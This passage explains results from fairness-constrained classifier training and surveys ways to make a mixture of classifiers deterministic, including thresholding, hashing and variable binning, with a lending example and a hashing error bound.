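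The theorem assumes a procedure that finds a nearly optimal model in each round, but the experiments used ordinary gradient steps. The steps for the model used hinge functions, and those for the multipliers used true counts. For the version with swap regret, the table gives the test error and the largest test violation, averaged over 100 random splits. The one-dataset method used all the training data for both kinds of step.

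| Dataset | One dataset: error | Violation | Two datasets: error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3% | 2.2 points | 19.9% | −0.8 points |
| Business Entity | 22.2% | 7.3 points | 22.1% | 7.2 points |
| Adult | 15.6% | 1.1 points | 16.9% | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 3.8 points | 37.8% | 0.4 points |

Splitting the data reduced the violation on three of the four datasets and raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of that increase probably comes from training the model on half as many examples. On Business Entity, both methods already violated the constraints on the data used to set the multipliers, so poor generalisation was not the only cause of the failure.

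### Making a mixture deterministic

When training produces a mixture of models, the developer may still want a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Thresholding, which takes the more likely decision for each input, can change the overall rate drastically, as it did with the lender's two cut-offs. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) analyses hashing, which often preserves the rate better.

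A hash function turns each input into a fixed, random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the classifier makes a positive decision if that number is below the mixture's probability of making one. When true counts set the multiplier under the 80% limit, the lender's mixture approves everyone rated above 0.748 and each of the rest with probability 73.3%. If the lender hashes the application numbers, it approves a fixed selection of about 73.3% of the lower-rated group, so the total stays close to 80%.

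The match is good only if no single input is too common. If one identical message makes up 10% of the traffic and the mixture blocks it half the time, any deterministic filter must block all the copies or none. Its handling of that message changes the overall rate by 5 points. For a single rate, the hashing theorem bounds the error with probability 1 − δ by approximately

√((1/δ) · Σ pᵢ² · fᵢ · (1 − fᵢ))

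where pᵢ is the share of traffic with input i and fᵢ is the mixture's probability of a positive decision. With 10,000 equally common messages, each blocked half the time, the bound is 2.2 points at 95% confidence. With a million it is 0.2 points.

However, hashing can treat nearly identical inputs differently, so a spammer could add a space to a blocked message and get a new decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines whether a deterministic classifier can preserve the overall rates and still treat similar people alike. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta propose a partial remedy called variable binning, which groups similar inputs, divides each group into bins whose sizes match the mixture's probabilities, and assigns one model to each bin. Neighbouring inputs usually share a bin and therefore a model.

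They tested the methods on mixtures of three to five classifiers, trained to have similar true positive rates for a protected group and the whole population. On test data from law students, thresholding changed the fairness measure by up to 11 points, compared with 3 for hashing and 2 for variable binning. On COMPAS, thresholding was the most faithful of the three. In a second task, the share of predictions in each of ten ranges had to be nearly the same for the protected group as for the whole population. For this task, variable binning changed the fairness measure by up to 18 points on test data from Wikipedia comments, while hashing changed it by 1.

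*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) obtains a single classifier by fixing the multipliers at their average from training and minimising the loss again. According to the paper, this may reduce accuracy or cause a mild violation. The violation could be larger, because at the lender's balancing multiplier this method could return either of the two tied cut-offs, including the one that approves everyone. Moving whichever cut-off it returns to 0.2 would meet the 80% limit exactly.
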